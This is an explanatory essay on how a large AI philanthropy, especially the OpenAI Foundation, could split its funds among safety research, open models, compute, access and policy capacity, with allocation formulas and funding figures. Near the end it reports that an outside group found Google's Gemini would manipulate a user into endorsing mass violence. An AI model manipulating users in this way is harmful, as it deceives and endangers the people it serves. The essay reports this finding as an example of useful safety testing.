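# How a Large AI Philanthropy Should Divide Its Money Between Safety Research, Access and Capacity Building

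## The foundations, their money and five ways to spend it

AI philanthropy is charitable giving that aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) turn out well for the public. It dates back to the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which historians usually treat as the start of AI research and to which the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500. For most of the time since, governments and companies supplied nearly all the money and foundations added small amounts. In the 2020s the companies that build the most capable AI systems became worth hundreds of billions of dollars each, and a sizeable part of their shares belongs to a charity or to people who have promised to give away most of their fortunes.

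A large AI philanthropy has to choose how to spend its money. It can pay researchers to make AI systems safer, fund models that anyone can download, buy computing power for universities, bring AI tools to people in poorer places, or help governments build the expertise to govern the technology. The OpenAI Foundation, the largest new funder, has more money for these purposes than any charity before it.

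### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control in 2019. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. Its US tax return for 2024 lists $7.6 million in grants under its largest programme.

OpenAI's present structure dates from 28 October 2025. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced it in *Built to benefit everyone* after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and held shares in it worth about $130 billion at the time. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The Foundation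 will also be entitled to more shares if the company reaches a set valuation.

By 31 December 2025 the holding had grown to $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is more than the Gates Foundation or Harvard University holds, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

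The Foundation could give away little of this money immediately. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out that the wealth exists on paper and consists mostly of a 26% stake in OpenAI. To turn shares into grants, the Foundation has to sell them, borrow against them or give them away, and OpenAI does not yet trade on a stock exchange. In June 2026 the company filed confidentially to go public but, as Inside Philanthropy reported, it has not decided when. The stake's value also depends on OpenAI's business, so the Foundation's budget for reducing the risks of AI depends on the commercial success of one AI developer.

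The Foundation has pledged far more than it has approved in grants, and approved more than it has paid out. In October 2025 Taylor divided its $25 billion pledge between curing diseases and "AI resilience", the Foundation's term for protecting society against the risks of AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that December that the Foundation had set no timetable for the pledge. In March 2026 Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* set a target of at least $1 billion over the following year, part of which counts towards the $25 billion. By early December, TMTPost reported, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants in eight months. It had paid out several hundred million dollars by then.

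The OpenAI Foundation's grants for 2025 totalled about $41 million, spread over more than 200 organisations. Nearly all of it came from one round in December, which the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes as $40.5 million for 208 community groups across the United States. Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation in California, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that this was "an embarrassingly small amount of money" given OpenAI's resources. The 2025 total was about 0.025% of the OpenAI Foundation's year-end assets, though the comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation had received its new stake only two months before. The $1 billion approved in 2026 is a better guide to its intentions and equals 0.6% of the same assets.

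The Foundation began with health research, opening its life sciences programme in April 2026 with $100 million of grants for work on Alzheimer's disease. In September it added more than $125 million for open scientific datasets, as described in *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026). Mahajan and Trefethen argue that AI can already make discoveries in parts of mathematics, where a proof needs no new observations, but that progress against disease will often require new data from the laboratory and the clinic. No single institution has enough reason to pay for data that everyone may use, so a foundation can fund it. One grantee, OpenADMET, will measure how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules, publish the results and run blind competitions in which AI models try to predict them. Another, CTD Commons, will try to acquire the regulatory files of failed drugs and publish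 them.

The OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the second large programme, AI resilience. His *Resilience in the age of AI* names four areas: defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. He writes that the early OpenAI team believed the benefits of AI depended mainly on solving alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He now sees alignment as one part of a larger task, which he compares to making electricity safe in homes. That required independent testing bodies and a national code as well as insulated wires. When he wrote, the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants across the programme.

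Smaller programmes deal with jobs and the economy, and with charities and community groups. In *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, Makanju opened the charities and community groups programme with a $100 million commitment to improve health outcomes.

### The other funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research for most of the past decade. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, though it now also advises other donors. It has directed more than $4 billion in grants since 2014, most of it to causes other than AI, such as global health and farm animal welfare.

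The seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. These are personal promises about shares in a private company, so the amount depends on the share price and the timing depends on when the founders sell or donate. The pledges and the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI are a main reason people in the charity sector expect a large increase in donations from AI wealth. In *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming. Are You Ready?*, Vota (2026) estimates that three new funds would give about $17 billion a year if they paid out 5%.

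Schmidt Sciences is the research charity of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. It funds scientific projects and fellowships in several fields, and in 2025 it began a programme on the science of AI safety with $10 million. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten US foundations led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years in October 2025. Its members focus mostly on how AI affects democracy, work, education and culture, and much less on how the models work internally.

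The OpenAI Foundation has twice the assets of the Gates Foundation, but its recruiting notice describes "a team that is still small". The Gates Foundation, with assets of about $77 billion at the end of 2024, spends around $9 billion a year, mostly on global health, and plans to spend all its money and close by 2045. Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research, set out in 2022 to spend £16 billion over ten years. Gates and Wellcome both took decades to build the staff, review procedures and partnerships they use to give that money away.

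### Private foundations and public charities

US tax law divides charities into private foundations and public charities, and the category affects how fast a funder must spend and on what. A private foundation typically gets its money from one person, family or company. A public charity is either an institution such as a university or hospital, or an organisation that usually gets at least a third of its support from the public or government over a five-year period. Many organisations with "foundation" in their names are public charities.

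The first difference is minimum spending. A private foundation must spend about 5% of the value of its investments each year on grants and the costs of its charitable work, and owes a 30% tax on any shortfall. Ordinary public charities have no such minimum.

The second is share ownership. In most cases, a private foundation and its insiders, such as major donors, managers and their families, may together own no more than 20% of a company's voting shares. Congress set this limit in 1969, partly because wealthy families were using foundations to keep control of their businesses. Most public charities have no such limit.

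Private foundations and public charities also face different rules on lobbying. A private foundation must pay a tax on any money it spends to influence legislation, and the tax is so heavy that it amounts to a ban. It may still publish nonpartisan analysis and give general support to charities that lobby with other funds. A public charity may lobby as long as this is not a substantial part of its work, or it can choose instead to follow a spending limit that rises with its budget, up to $1 million a year. Neither may campaign for or against a candidate for office.

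OpenAI's nonprofit claims to be a public charity. It filed its 2024 return on Form 990, whereas every private foundation must file Form 990-PF. Its new name in October 2025 did not in itself change its category.

If it were a private foundation, it would have to spend more than $8 billion a year, based on its year-end assets, about eight times what it approved in the eight months to December 2026. It would also have to cut its 26% stake to 20% or less, if those shares all carry votes. As a public charity it has neither obligation, and its own board decides how fast it spends. Taylor chairs both that board and the company's, which raises conflicts of interest. Public charity status is less useful for AI policy work, because the $1 million lobbying limit would be only 0.1% of a $1 billion budget.

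### Five uses of the money

*Safety research* is work on making AI systems behave as intended, testing them and limiting the harm they can do. It includes attempts to interpret a model's internal activity, tests for dangerous abilities, and methods for keeping a system under human control. One funder of this work is the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies set up in late 2023 with over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund chose one group of projects from more than 100 proposals. Companies do a lot of this research themselves, so a foundation usually looks for work they neglect, such as evaluation by people outside the companies.

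*Open models* are either open-weight or fully open. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so other researchers can reproduce it and trace a behaviour back to its source. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, to build fully open models for science.

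*Academic compute* means the processors and cloud time available to university and other non-commercial researchers. Training and studying large models takes thousands of specialised chips, which few universities own. Empire AI, a computing centre that universities in New York State share, started in 2024 with more than $400 million from the state, the universities and private donors, including the Simons Foundation.

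*Access* is the ability of people in poorer countries and communities to use AI and gain from it. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation committed $60 million to bring AI weather and crop-disease forecasts to 100 million farmers over three years (*AI forecasting for smallholder farmers*, 2026). That is 60 cents a farmer, which is plausible only because AI has made forecasts cheap to compute and the money goes through governments and phone services that already reach farmers. One of the six recipients, AIM for Scale, will use its $10 million to help governments in South and Southeast Asia and East Africa deliver the forecasts (Toler, *AIM for Scale receives $10 million to bring AI-powered weather services*).

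*Policy capacity* is the people, institutions and knowledge that a government or public body needs to govern AI. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows with technical knowledge in congressional offices and federal agencies. Helping governments use AI is a different purpose. For example, the $50 million partnership that the Rockefeller Foundation announced with the OpenAI Foundation will help cities improve public services with AI. A city may learn something about governing AI along the way, but the grant mainly funds access.

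Sorting the OpenAI Foundation's published commitments by these definitions gives a lopsided picture.

| Commitment | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Alzheimer's, first grants | $100 million | Health research, outside the five |
| Public Data for Health | over $125 million | Health research, outside the five |
| AI Resilience, first grants | over $130 million | Safety research in part; also biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people |
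| Health outcomes through civil society | $100 million | Mainly access |
| Weather forecasts for farmers | $60 million | Access |
| People-First AI Fund, 2025 and 2026 | $100 million | Access, within the United States |
| Cities, with the Rockefeller Foundation | $50 million | Mainly access |

These commitments total about $665 million. Roughly a third is for health research, which is not among the five uses. Nearly half is for access if the People-First grants are counted. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes these grants as unrestricted, so the 163 nonprofits in the latest round may choose any AI product or none. Safety research receives some part of the $130 million for resilience, and none of the commitments is specifically for open models or university computing power. The list is incomplete, since the Foundation had approved $1 billion by December, but it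 shows that a pledge for "resilience" can differ greatly from a budget for safety research.

### Why the uses compete

The Foundation has $167 billion in assets but cannot pay for everything, first because it can spend only the cash it raises from its shares. A computing centre on the scale of Empire AI would take 40% of an annual budget of $1 billion.

Staff are even scarcer. Someone has to find each grantee, judge the proposal and follow the work, and few people can judge AI safety proposals. The OpenAI Foundation was hiring for more than 20 roles in 2026, including a head of grant operations to build systems for giving at this scale. It hired its head of life sciences, Jacob Trefethen, from Coefficient Giving, where he had overseen more than $500 million in grants. Such a move shifts an experienced grantmaker between funders without adding to the total supply. If the same few officers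 must handle both safety research and policy work, an extra programme in one field leaves them less attention for the other.

These kinds of work also need the same researchers. A person who can train a large language model could build an open one, test a company's model for dangerous abilities or advise a government agency on what to require of developers. AI companies want the same person and can usually pay more. A foundation that doubles its spending on open models may therefore draw engineers away from safety research, including projects it funds, until universities and training programmes produce more of them.

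But the uses also depend on one another, which makes it harder to divide the budget cleanly. Safety researchers at universities need chips, as well as models whose parameters and training data they can inspect. A grant for chips achieves little if nobody on campus knows how to use them, and funding a researcher's salary may achieve as little if the researcher has no chips.

The OpenAI Foundation has begun to treat computing power as an alternative to cash grants. A team under Lennart Heim, previously a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, is securing processors, access to models and "tokens" (units of use of an AI model) for grantees. The advertisement for the team's first programme officers, OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Resources*, offers $220,000 to $300,000 a year. The officers are to find out where such resources do the most good, at what point additional amounts achieve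 less, how much an organisation can absorb, and whether giving resources directly creates more value than giving cash.

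## Dividing a budget by what the last dollar achieves

Suppose a foundation has divided its budget, and one more dollar for safety research would do twice as much good as the last dollar it gave to academic compute. It can do more good with the same budget by moving money from compute to safety research. As it does, it uses up the best unfunded safety projects and drops its weakest compute grants, so the gap between the two narrows. It has nothing left to gain from moving money once the last dollar does equal good in every use it funds.

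Economists call the good done by one more dollar the marginal return. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes how Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, equalises marginal returns in its global health work. Staff convert the expected benefits of each grant into one unit, the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. They fund a grant only if it achieves more than a set number of these units per dollar, a threshold they call the bar.

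The rule depends on diminishing returns. If the thousandth grant to a field did as much good as the first, the foundation should put its whole budget into the best field.

### The formula

Let x be the total that a use receives in a year from all funders, in billions of dollars. Economists often write the good this spending does as w·x^(1−η)/(1−η). The marginal return is the derivative, w·x^(−η). The weight w is the marginal return when the use receives $1 billion, and η (eta) determines how steeply the marginal return falls as spending grows.

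The best division gives every funded use the same return on its last dollar, λ (lambda), which is the foundation's bar. Solving w·x^(−η) = λ for total spending x gives x = (w/λ)^(1/η). Since λ is the same for every funded use, x is proportional to w^(1/η).

When η equals 1, the original expression would divide by zero, so w·ln x replaces it. The marginal return is then w/x, and total spending on each area is proportional to its w. These returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good.

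### Counting other funders' money first

The formula sets total spending on each use by all funders, so a foundation has to subtract what others already spend. Suppose uses A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and returns are logarithmic. Other funders spend $1 billion on A, $4 billion on B and nothing on C, and the foundation has $5 billion.

Dividing the $10 billion total by weight would put $5 billion into A, $3 billion into B and $2 billion into C. But B already has $4 billion, and the foundation cannot take the extra $1 billion back. So it gives B nothing and divides the remaining $6 billion between A and C in the ratio 5 to 2.

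| Use | Weight | Others spend | Grant | Total | Marginal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | $1 billion | $3.29 billion | $4.29 billion | 0.117 |
| B | 0.3 | $4 billion | $0 | $4 billion | 0.075 |
| C | 0.2 | $0 | $1.71 billion | $1.71 billion | 0.117 |

The last dollar does as much good in A as in C. The first dollar given to B would do only 64% as much, so B gets no grant until the foundation's budget passes $8.3 billion.

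A foundation that ignored the other funders would split its $5 billion by weight, into $2.5 billion, $1.5 billion and $1 billion. Its last dollar in C would do nearly four times as much good as its last dollar in B. It could have done as much good with $4.1 billion by following the rule.

Whose money to count is not always obvious. Oehlsen counts spending that goes through channels Open Philanthropy might fund itself and typically leaves out private investment. If only half of the $4 billion for B counts under this rule, the grants become $3 billion for A, $0.4 billion for B and $1.6 billion for C. AI safety research raises the same question, because companies direct much of their safety work at their own products.

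Other funders' budgets also change. GiveWell, which recommends charities after estimating how much good each dollar does, expected to raise $421 million in 2024 from sources other than Coefficient Giving but raised only $307 million. The shortfall left better projects unfunded, and Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) lists it as a minor reason for giving more.

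Some funders leave a field when a large funder enters it. If the foundation's grant to A leads another donor to move $1 billion from A to B, then $1 billion of the grant has in effect funded B. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual*, a post by abrahamrowe (2025), makes the general point for organisations that try to influence other people's giving.

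### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders often judge a cause by its importance, tractability and neglectedness. Multiplied together, these make up a marginal return:

good per extra dollar = (good per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in spending) × (percentage increase in spending per extra dollar)

The three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. An extra $1 million raises spending by 10% in a field that receives $10 million, and by 0.1% in a field that receives $1 billion. If returns are logarithmic, the product of importance and tractability is the constant w, and neglectedness is 1/x.

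Oehlsen treats the three as proxies for cost-effectiveness, for use when a direct estimate is too difficult, and illustrates them with lead poisoning. In 2019, lead exposure caused about 900,000 deaths and the loss of some 22 million years of healthy life. Philanthropists spent about 45 cents on the problem for each of those years, roughly a hundredth of the figure for malaria and tuberculosis. There was also some evidence that money could help. In Bangladesh, researchers and the government cut the share of turmeric samples contaminated with lead from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021.

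Oehlsen finds tractability harder to judge than importance or neglectedness, because many causes fall into a vague middle range. This is a serious problem for AI funding, since a field may have little money because few people know how to make progress in it. A funder who looked only at importance and neglectedness would rate such a field too highly.

### How steeply returns fall

Owen Cotton-Barratt set out the usual argument for logarithmic returns in a series of essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Cotton-Barratt imagines a field with many separate problems, whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude and is unrelated to the benefit of solving them. About as many problems cost around $1 million to solve as cost around $10 million or $100 million. Solving each batch costs ten times as much as solving the one before, but yields roughly the same benefit. So each tenfold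 increase in spending adds about the same amount of good.

Returns to research spending are roughly logarithmic, and this does not depend much on how well researchers choose their problems. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, researchers work at once on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Raising total spending from 200 units to 1,000 cuts the marginal return to about a quarter of its earlier level, compared with a fifth under exactly logarithmic returns. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) finds the pattern in data on drug approvals, falling production costs and the history of research.

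He warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. At the beginning it gives absurd answers, because w/x grows without limit as x approaches zero. In the example, use C would receive money however small its weight, just because nobody else funds it. Parts of AI safety are young enough for this to matter.

Returns fall more slowly in some kinds of work than in others. Open Philanthropy estimated in 2021 that η was 0.375 for GiveWell's recommendations, which means doubling the money cuts the marginal return by 23%. If returns were logarithmic, doubling the money would cut it by half. GiveWell's charities mostly deliver goods such as bed nets and vitamins, which they can buy in larger quantities. Open Philanthropy expected research and advocacy to be closer to logarithmic because they depend more on people.

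The online essay *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* connects these numbers to the supply of good projects. If the amount that can be spent on projects above a given cost-effectiveness follows a power law, returns take the form used here, and η is one divided by the exponent. Halving the minimum cost-effectiveness a funder accepts then doubles the amount worth spending when η is 1, and multiplies it by more than six when η is 0.375.

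In July 2026, Coefficient Giving lowered its bar from about 2,000 units of good per dollar to about 1,000 and raised its 2026 grant to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. It made both changes mainly because it expected more money from its main donors and others in future years. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) also notes that returns fall more slowly for GiveWell than for Coefficient Giving's own grants, so its GiveWell funding responds more to a change in the bar.

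Philip Trammell argues in *Against much financial risk tolerance* that returns may also fall faster than logarithmically within a single cause. A donor can avoid some of that fall by funding new causes. None of these estimates comes from AI grants, though economists have measured diminishing returns among individual science grants.

### When the weights are guesses

The formula needs a weight for each use, and nobody can measure the good done by a safety paper and by a better harvest in the same unit. Even in global health, which has far more data, funders rely on judgement. In 2021 Open Philanthropy doubled the value it placed on a year of healthy life, from $50,000 to $100,000, and called any particular choice "fairly arbitrary". It was not confident that its bar was right to within a factor of two. Plant (2022), in *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy's Cause Prioritisation Framework*,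 points out that in practice the framework compares only two outcomes, higher income and longer life. Safety research and policy capacity may eventually affect both, but estimating how much would take a long chain of guesses.

The guesses are least reliable for the kinds of grants an AI foundation would make. In 2025, staff at GiveWell and Coefficient Giving estimated the value of a sample of each other's grants. For GiveWell's grants, Coefficient Giving's estimates were on average only 1.11 times GiveWell's. For Coefficient Giving's grants, many of which fund policy and research, its estimates were about three times GiveWell's.

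An error of that size does less damage when returns fall steeply. Suppose the foundation in the example believes C's weight is 0.6 when it is really 0.2. The last column of the table below shows how much of its $5 billion it in effect wastes, measured as before against the smaller budget that could have done the same good.

| η | Correct grants to A, B and C | Waste if the foundation rates C three times too high |
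|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | $4.52 billion, $0, $0.48 billion | $1.65 billion |
| 1 (logarithmic) | $3.29 billion, $0, $1.71 billion | $0.77 billion |
| 2 | $2.68 billion, $0, $2.32 billion | $0.41 billion |

When returns fall slowly, the formula concentrates money on whichever use appears best, so a wrong weight misdirects more of it. Under logarithmic returns, rating C three times too high wastes less than the $0.9 billion lost by ignoring the other funders. A foundation can correct the second mistake by finding out what they spend.

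### Uses that affect one another

The formula also treats each use as separate, although spending on one can change the value of another. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (Howes, 2021) discusses a model in which the probability that a disaster causes extinction is the probability that it starts, times the probability that it then grows, and so on. If an AI-assisted attack has a 10% chance of starting and a 20% chance of then spreading, the total risk is 2%, and halving the first probability removes one percentage point. If better defences had already cut the second probability to 10%, the same work would remove only half a point.

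This makes each dollar worth less, but it need not change how the foundation divides its budget. If doubling the money for each stage cuts that stage's probability by a fixed proportion, minimising the product of these probabilities is the same as maximising the sum of w·ln x across stages. Here x is a stage's funding, and its weight w depends on how fast its probability falls. The logarithmic rule therefore still gives the right split.

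Comparing what the last dollar achieves is harder for uses that must be funded together in fixed proportions, such as university researchers and their chips. The foundation should treat the pair as one use and divide the money within it according to what the work requires. When one use harms another, as when a freely downloadable model helps attackers as well as researchers, the foundation should subtract the expected harm from the first use's weight.

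### Projects with a minimum scale

Comparing what the last dollar achieves can mislead when a project achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size. Suppose C is a computing centre that needs $2 billion to open. The formula gives it $1.71 billion, which is too little to open it.

The foundation has to compare whole plans instead. It can give the centre $2 billion and A the remaining $3 billion, or give A all $5 billion. Total spending on A would be $4 billion under the first plan and $6 billion under the second, which would do 0.5·ln(6/4), or about 0.20, more units of good through A. The centre is worth building only if it would do more good than that. Oehlsen admits that Open Philanthropy's method may share this weakness, overrating marginal changes and underrating the chance of transformation.

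A new programme also has a minimum scale, because someone has to run it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, judged in 2016 that each cause gained a great deal from one full-time employee with part-time support from one to three others, and much less from additional staff.

### Worldview diversification

Karnofsky's main answer to unreliable weights is for a large funder to put significant resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible, instead of relying on one set of weights. *Worldview Diversification* (2016) uses "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving, such as the belief that preventing global catastrophes matters most.

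Part of his case rests on diminishing returns. He guesses that, past a certain point, ten times as much money for a cause accomplishes only about twice as much. If one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, and an ordinary one produces one unit of good from a tenth of the budget, then the best one produces five units from a tenth and ten from the whole budget. An equal split produces 14 units, five from the best worldview and one from each of the other nine.

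Dividing the budget by marginal returns gives a better answer than either. Karnofsky's guess corresponds to an η of about 0.7. At that value, the formula gives the best worldview 53% of the budget and each of the others 5%, for a total of about 15.7 units. This part of his argument is therefore an application of the rule.

Karnofsky's other argument does not require a common unit. He imagines people with different values agreeing on how to use money before they know which of them will be rich. They might all accept that a very rich person should put some money into the causes each of them cares about most, up to the point of strongly diminishing returns. He guesses that the rich person would lose about half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, and that the others would gain far more.

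The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, relies mostly on the claim that some values cannot be measured on a shared scale. It describes four worldviews, which focus on global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals. Coefficient Giving generally divides money among them by how credible it finds each one, and accepts that this will not maximise good by any single standard.

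Karnofsky himself raises the main objection. If one worldview is 10,000 times better than the rest, even a 1% chance that it is correct justifies spending everything on it. His argument from diminishing returns works only if the worldviews have fairly similar expected value. Separate budgets can also be wasteful when two programmes can be compared, because the funder may pay for a weak project in one while turning down a stronger one in the other.

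Coefficient Giving's leaders also disagree about this. When they explained their 2026 grant to GiveWell, Alexander Berger saw some extra value in diversifying towards safer work with stronger evidence, but Otis Reid thought the cost-effectiveness comparison already captured those benefits.

There is no agreed way to set the shares. Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, suggests dividing capital into "buckets" based on the probability of each worldview, the value at stake and agreements about fairness, but a funder still has to choose the numbers.

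An AI foundation needs separate buckets of money for choices that depend partly on values, such as whether to help farmers now or reduce the risk of a future catastrophe. It can compare marginal returns directly when the question is mostly one of fact, such as whether a safety researcher gains more from chips or from a fully open model.

### Hits-based giving

Funders who are unsure of the weights are also tempted to prefer projects they can measure. Under hits-based giving, which Karnofsky set out in 2016, a funder accepts that most of its grants may fail as long as a few succeed on a large enough scale. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths with one that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Each prevents an expected 500 deaths, so a funder interested only in expected good should value them equally.

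The page cites past successes to support the approach. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research that began the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's money led to the contraceptive pill. Coefficient Giving began large-scale support for David Baker's protein design laboratory in 2017, when he was struggling to fund his plan to use machine learning, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Coefficient Giving has also had failures. Its grants for gene drives, a genetic technique against malaria, have not yet saved lives, and after COVID-19, governments never authorised most of the pandemic funding its grantees sought.

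A list of famous successes is weak evidence of how often such bets pay off, because the failures are mostly forgotten. The online post *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to count them and offered $1,500 to whoever carried it out.

A funder that picks the projects with the highest estimates will tend to pick those it has overestimated, and estimates for speculative projects have the largest errors. Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. It treats this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk work, even when a riskier project has a higher estimate.

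Some people think a donor should consider more than expected good. The philosophy paper *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* considers donors who dislike risk or unknown odds. A donor who dislikes risk may prefer the certain 500 lives to the 10% chance of 5,000. A donor who dislikes only unknown odds has no reason to avoid that bet, but may avoid speculative research whose chance of success nobody knows.

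Hits-based giving also fits poorly with the smooth curves used above. Cotton-Barratt's argument about a field of many problems excludes cases in which one discovery is worth far more than the next, which are the cases a hits-based funder looks for. He argues that expected returns to a single problem of unknown difficulty are still roughly logarithmic, so a foundation can use the formula to plan its spending. But it cannot expect the actual results to follow the curve, and a programme with no successes after five years may have been a bad choice or just unlucky. To help tell these apart, Coefficient Giving's staff forecast each grant's chance of success and check the forecasts later.

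## What safety research money buys

The marginal return on a safety grant depends on how much other funders already spend, and that amount roughly tripled in 2026. The table gives estimates for the main philanthropic funders of AI safety.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Its own forecast |
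| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | First six months, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Guess based on its early grants |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Its announced range of $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million | Plan for a new fund |
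| Four smaller funders | $19 million | over $10 million | Partial figures |

Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The columns add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, but some dollars are counted more than once. For example, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both gave starting money to Lightcone Commons, so its budget may overlap with those of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving also advises dozens of other AI safety donors, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by one of its staff. If Longview advises any of the same donors, both organizations may count the same gift.

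Funders' statements support some of these figures better than others. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is a little below the table's $400 million, which is the sum of public grants from two of its funds. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

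Commitments can cover several years of spending, however. Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. A foundation that counted the whole $1 billion as 2026 spending would think the field better funded this year than it is, and could then underestimate how much money its grantees already have in 2027.

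The Longview estimate is less certain because the 2025 total of over $50 million in Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* covers every catastrophic risk the organisation works on. Longview directly controls only a small part of the money. Its *Frontier AI Fund* reports that the fund paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first nine months.

The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain. If the $130 million that Zaremba announced were split evenly among the Foundation's four resilience areas, model safety would get only about $33 million.

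### From a call for proposals to a finished project

Governments add a smaller amount. The largest open competition for this work is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million (about $36 million) by the time it chose its first projects. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* also lists Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences among the partners.

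The competition drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff scored each one on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. They helped those applicants improve their research plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board made the final choice. Sixty projects received money, about 7.5% of applications. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and could come with cloud computing and credits for using AI models.

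At the average grant of about £450,000, the 41 shortlisted proposals that missed out would have cost around £18 million ($25 million), which is a rough estimate of how much more the field could have absorbed. Some probably deserved to fail, but all had already passed one expert screen, and a foundation could have read them much more cheaply than it could have found new ones. UK AISI announced another round for summer 2026 but later said a similar programme was unlikely that year.

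Coefficient Giving increasingly works by invitation. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, to start an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. Most of its grants now need approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated them. It also closed an open call for proposals to give staff more time to look for founders.

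Invitations are faster than open calls, but a funder can invite only people it knows or can find. The UK competition reached economists such as Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will use the theory of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems. It also reached physicists at Stanford who want to make AI training more predictable. A foundation with few staff could find new people through open calls and make quick grants by invitation to groups it already trusts.

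### Whether anyone uses the result

Most of a research grant pays for people and computing power. The researchers produce a paper, a test or a piece of software, which protects the public only if a developer or regulator uses it.

In one case, outside safety research quickly led a developer to improve its model. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tested whether AI models would try to persuade users of harmful ideas. Google's Gemini refused direct requests to endorse mass violence but would manipulate a user into endorsing it. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that after FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on these topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge then gave FAR.AI $500,000 to develop manipulation tests for the EU's AI Office. Founders Pledge has an interest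 in presenting its grantee well, but the sequence of events is unusually clear.

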